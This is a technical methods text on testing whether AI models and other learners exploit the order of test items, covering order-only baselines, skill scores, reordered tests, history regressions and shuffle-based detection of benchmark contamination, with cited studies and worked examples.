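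Dividing the questions at random between training and test sets would be a mistake for an order-only baseline. The baseline could use a question's position to infer its answer from the answers on either side, but the real learner never has the later ones. The tester should train the baseline on the earlier part of the sequence and test it on the later part.

A high score on an order-only control shows only that order could explain that much of the result. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model that saw only part of each sentence-pair problem was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model that saw everything. They then edited 600 problems to change the right answer without changing the part the first model had seen. The full model was right on 75% to 90% of the edited problems for seven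 of the eight kinds of edit, but on only 42% for the eighth, so it sometimes relied on the shortcut but mostly didn't.

### The skill score on an AI test

The skill score from the card-guessing experiments takes account of how far a learner actually followed the order. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 200 two-choice items and learns the right answer after each one, beginning with a practice item that doesn't count. The right answer differs from the previous one 70% of the time. The model gets 142 right:

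| Model's choice | Items | Chance of being right from the order alone | Expected hits | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the last right answer | 140 | 70% | 98 | 111 |
| Same as the last right answer | 60 | 30% | 18 | 31 |
| All | 200 | 58% on average | 116 | 142 |

A tester who assumes that guessing scores 50% would expect 100 hits, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. The model's 142 hits are 5.9 standard deviations above that, which would happen by luck about once in 700 million tests. But given the model's choices, the order alone would produce 116 hits on average. If we treat every guess as having a 58% chance of being a hit, the standard deviation is 6.98, and the skill score of 26 is 3.7 standard deviations above zero. That would happen by luck about once in 10,000 tests, so the evidence of skill is still strong.

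With the separate probabilities of 70% and 30%, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 6.48, which puts the result 4.0 standard deviations above zero. Using only the average is therefore slightly too cautious.

The best blind predictor, like the perfect card counter, would be too strict a comparison. It would always choose the opposite of the last answer and would average 140 hits, almost as many as the model got.

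A skill score near zero means that the order could account for the hits. As in the card tests, the main weakness is that the tester needs the right probabilities. If the answer actually changed 80% of the time, the expected number of hits would be 124 and the skill score only 18. It is better to estimate that rate from other lists made in the same way, because an estimate from the 200 answers themselves would carry some of their chance variation into the correction.

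The same reasoning applies to positions when there is no feedback. In the Ukrainian exam, A was the right answer to 28.9% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the cleaned-up set when given only the answer options. It chose A 92% of the time, which alone would produce a score of about 28.7%, so the result is little evidence that it used clues in the options.

Baselines can also vary with a question's position in a test. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports results for questions about images, asked in a fixed sequence. Always giving the most common answer scored 27.5% on the fourth question and 41.4% on the fifth, a what-if version of the fourth that was meant to be harder. Every model scored higher on the fifth question than on the fourth. The intended order of difficulty appeared only after correcting for the baseline.

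### Testing in a different order

In a changed-order test, the tester trains or prompts a model with one order and tests it with another. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on the original order.

The tester should use the same items in both orders, because only items whose result changes help show which order is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives an exact test for this kind of comparison. Suppose that of 640 items, 80 go from right to wrong in the new order and 48 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 32/640, or 5 percentage points. If the order made no difference, each of the 128 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 80 going from right to wrong would be about 0.3%.

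The number of items needed depends on d, the share whose result changes. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a test of n items will detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.802 × √(d/n)

For a fall of 5 points, this means

n = (2.802/0.05)² × d ≈ 3,140 × d

If 10% of the results change between orders, the tester needs about 314 items, and if 20% change, about 628. If each order used different items, the tester would need roughly 1,320 items per order for a model that is right about 70% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they reduce the noise without requiring extra resources.

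*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns of a common mistake in calculating how many items a test needs. Some standard calculators give the variance for one set of answers, and a user who applies the correction for pairing to that figure will get only half the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on a hypothetical difference of 3 points.

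Trying many orders needs a stricter threshold than comparing two. *Video-Index* (2026) describes an audit that runs a model on nine orders of the answer options and flags a benchmark if the gap between the best and worst scores exceeds

2.326 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

where c is the chance level. For 1,000 four-option questions, the threshold is 3.2 points. The square root is the standard deviation of one guesser's score, but the gap between the best and worst of nine independent scores averages about three standard deviations. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore usually trigger the flag. Real models repeat many of their answers, which makes the gap smaller, but the audit could still raise false alarms on very hard tests.

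Accuracy may also fall because the new order is unfamiliar and disrupts the model in some other way. The pattern of errors can help distinguish this from reliance on the old order. Suppose a model scores 90% when the right answers alternate and 70% when their order is random. In the random list, about half the answers will still differ from the one before. A model that relied on alternation might get 88% of those items right and 52% of the rest, whereas a general disruption should lower accuracy to about 70% on both.

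If accuracy doesn't fall, the test may have had too few items, or the new order may contain the same cue, as it did in the EEG recordings whose two sessions showed the classes in the same order.

### Probe trials and frozen memory

Experimenters who train animals sometimes include probe trials, in which the animal gets no reward no matter what it does. These trials show how the animal responds to an item when the outcome can't teach it anything.

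Testers should check for a sequence cue on the trial after the probe, because an animal on a probe trial still knows where the last reward was and lacks that information only on the next trial. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* describes a ferret that tended to go to the spout opposite the one that had just rewarded it, although both were equally likely to give a reward. The habit was stronger when the sound it had to detect was faint, so probes should include hard items.

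If the right answers alternate strictly, hiding one of them makes little difference, because the animal can continue the pattern. A stronger test uses several probes in a row, starting at an unpredictable point. If accuracy then falls, the animal was probably using feedback, though it may also have lost interest after going unrewarded.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the learner may be supplying its own feedback. Braun, Urai and Donner (2018), in *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices*, asked 22 people to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving up or down and never told them whether they were right. The direction repeated from one trial to the next 80% of the time in some sessions and 20% of the time in others. People became more inclined to repeat their answers in the first kind of session and to alternate in the second. They knew such sequences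 would occur but not in which sessions. The adjustment was larger after correct or fast answers, when they were probably more confident.

A model that gets most items right could also detect a pattern in the answers without seeing an answer key, so withholding feedback reliably removes the cue only when the learner can't work out the earlier answers.

For an agent with memory, the tester can compare three conditions on the same new tasks. In this invented example, the agent loses some of its score at each step:

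| Memory during the test | What the agent can use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Still updating | Old notes and lessons from the latest tasks | 80% |
| Frozen | Old notes only | 72% |
| Cleared | Nothing from earlier tasks | 60% |

Recent tasks contributed 8 points and the older notes 12. Neither figure shows that the agent used a sequence cue, because clearing the memory removes useful methods along with any record of earlier answers. The tester can separate the two effects by deleting the earlier answers from the notes but keeping the methods. A programming agent may also leave files behind, so the tester has to reset its workspace as well as its notes.

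### Regression on earlier answers

A log of past answers can show the influence of order without any new test. The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Researchers in that field had usually assumed that successive answers were independent. In 1952, Verplanck, Collier and Cotton showed 16 students 300 equally faint flashes per session and asked after each one whether they had seen it (*Non-independence of successive responses in measurements of the visual threshold*).

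In 57 of the 64 sessions, the answers depended significantly on earlier ones, nearly always because the students tended to repeat themselves. If someone says "yes" 150 times and "no" 150 times, independent answers will form about 75 runs of "yes". The average result in this experiment corresponds to about 50 such runs.

A slow change in how often someone says "yes" can look like dependence between answers. Someone who says "yes" throughout the first half and "no" throughout the second will have very long runs. Verplanck, Cotton and Collier checked for this in a follow-up with six men (*Previous training as a determinant of response dependency at the threshold*) by counting the "yes" answers in each set of ten trials. Three of the men said "yes" slightly less often over time, but the answers of the other three, who showed no such decline, also depended on earlier ones.

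Researchers now usually fit a regression. Braun and colleagues used one of this form, with the previous seven trials:

P(response t = "up") = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × g(δ + αsₜ + Σₖ (uₖrₜ₋ₖ + vₖyₜ₋ₖ))

The function g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The variable sₜ combines the strength and direction of the current stimulus, and α is the person's sensitivity to it. The person's response k trials ago is rₜ₋ₖ and the right answer on that trial is yₜ₋ₖ, each coded as 1 for "up" and −1 for "down". The parameter δ represents a general preference for one answer, while γ and λ allow for lapses of attention. *Adaptive biasing of action-selective cortical build-up activity by stimulus history* uses the same equation, but with the number of earlier trials chosen to suit the data.

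The weights for the last trial can identify simple habits:

| Habit | Weight on the last response (u₁) | Weight on the last right answer (v₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last response | Positive | 0 |
| Alternating responses | Negative | 0 |
| Win-stay/lose-shift | 0 | Positive |
| Choosing the opposite of the last right answer | 0 | Negative |

If u₁ is the weight on the previous response and v₁ is the weight on the previous right answer, the tendency to repeat a response is u₁ + v₁ after a correct response and u₁ − v₁ after an error. The regression has to include both past responses and past right answers, because the two mostly match when the learner is usually right. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history* points out that splitting the data by one of two correlated variables can hide an effect or create a false one.

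A language model's log has no measured stimulus strength, so the tester can ask the model each question in a fresh session and use its preference there, ln(P(A)/P(B)), as sₜ. Suppose α is 1, v₁ is −0.8 and all the other weights are 0. If the model has no preference on an item, its chance of repeating the last right answer falls from 50% to 31%. If it would have given that answer 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 90%. The order's influence will therefore be easiest to see on items that are hard for the model.

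A clear history weight shows that earlier trials are linked to later responses, but it doesn't show that this link raised the score. For example, a habit of alternating responses will usually lower accuracy if the answers are in random order. A lack of clear weights doesn't rule out a link either, because a model might use a combination of earlier answers that the equation leaves out.

A strongly patterned order can also produce misleading history weights. To check for this, Braun and colleagues simulated people who didn't adjust to the sequences. A tester can do the same by simulating answers from the model's fresh-session preferences and fitting the regression to those answers. Any large history weights that result must come from the method.

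### The shuffle test for leaked benchmarks

Separate calls and frozen weights don't help if the model learned the test during training. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, proposed detecting this from item order. A model trained on a benchmark file may have memorized which item follows which. If so, it will give the file a higher probability in its published order than in other orders.

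The tester joins the items into one long text and calculates the model's probability for it, then does the same for m random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p = 1/100 = 0.01, because each of the 100 orderings would be equally likely to score highest if the model had never seen the file and the items were in no particular order.

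With m shuffles, this method can't give a p below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the list into sections of neighbouring items. For each section, they subtract the average score of the shuffled versions from the score of the published order, and then test whether the average difference is above zero.

To measure the test's limits, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text mixed with copies of known benchmarks, most with about 1,000 items. They could not reliably detect a benchmark that appeared once. They began to detect some at two copies and put the detection threshold at about four. Every benchmark with ten or more copies gave a p-value below one in a billion. When they tested existing models such as LLaMA 2 on eight public benchmarks, they found little sign of widespread leaks. The lowest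 p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given how many tests they ran.

A positive result is evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark only if the published order is random. Many benchmarks group related items, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it was never trained on the file. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) reports this problem with PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. LLaVA-OneVision tested positive (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016), a general model with no known training on medical questions. The likely reason is that PathVQA groups questions by source.

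Xu and colleagues also sorted the items by a hash, a scrambled code calculated from each item's identifier, and the effect disappeared. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because the effect would also disappear if the model had memorised the published order. The comparison with BLIP-2 was more informative. On another benchmark, SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL preferred the published order (p = 0.0005), while BLIP-2 and a second general model showed no significant preference (p = 0.31 and 0.97).

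On part of a third benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the published order tended to score higher than shuffled orders under five models, while BLIP-2 had a p-value of 1.000. That p-value means practically every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order under BLIP-2, which would be very unlikely if the published order were random, unless many of the scores were tied. The published order may therefore have some structure that lowers its score under BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues treat the BLIP-2 result as clean, but this possibility weakens the comparison.

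A negative result is even weaker evidence. In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) trained Llama 2 on known shares of six benchmarks and tested five detection methods. None of the methods tracked the amount of leaked data. The shuffle test gave p = 0.81 for a model trained on the entire MMLU test set. The methods also rarely agreed with one another.

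This was a hard case for the shuffle test. Samuel and colleagues used only 100 items per benchmark, went through the training data three times, and replaced the original answers with worked solutions. Oren and colleagues had already said that their test detects word-for-word copies and may need about four of them. But developers do rewrite answers this way, so such a leak could easily go unnoticed. The test also requires the probability that a model assigns to a text, which Samuel and colleagues could not get for GPT-4 or Claude 3.

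Even a correct positive result doesn't show that the leak raised the model's score. To estimate that, the tester needs new questions of similar difficulty.

Developers who know the order of their own training data can use a related test. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model had been built from another. Models tend to remember later training examples better, so the researchers measured whether a suspect model gave higher probabilities to examples that came later in the original model's training. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should show no such trend, so the test avoids the problem of grouped items.

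### Which checks to run first

Before collecting any results, the tester can run the planned analysis on the order alone, as in the same analysis approach. The next steps depend on the kind of test:

| Setting | First check | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| Static test | Count the right answers in each position to find the best score from always choosing the same one | Repeat the test in a new order. If the benchmark is public and the model gives probabilities, run the shuffle test |
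| Stream | Compare the model with the last-label rule and a trained order-only baseline | Score the model on items further ahead |
| Training run | Train an order-only baseline on the labels, in the order the model will receive them | Test on separate items in random order and see whether the errors follow the old pattern |
| Agent with memory | Freeze the notes and test on new tasks with randomly placed answers | Repeat with the notes cleared. If the answers can't be moved, use the skill score and a regression on the log |

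If an order-only baseline scores well but the model remains accurate when the items are reordered, the original order contained a shortcut that the model probably didn't need. If the baseline scores no better than chance but the model's accuracy falls in the new order, the baseline may be too weak to detect a pattern, or the new order may have disrupted the model. The tester can then try a stronger baseline and check which items the model got wrong.
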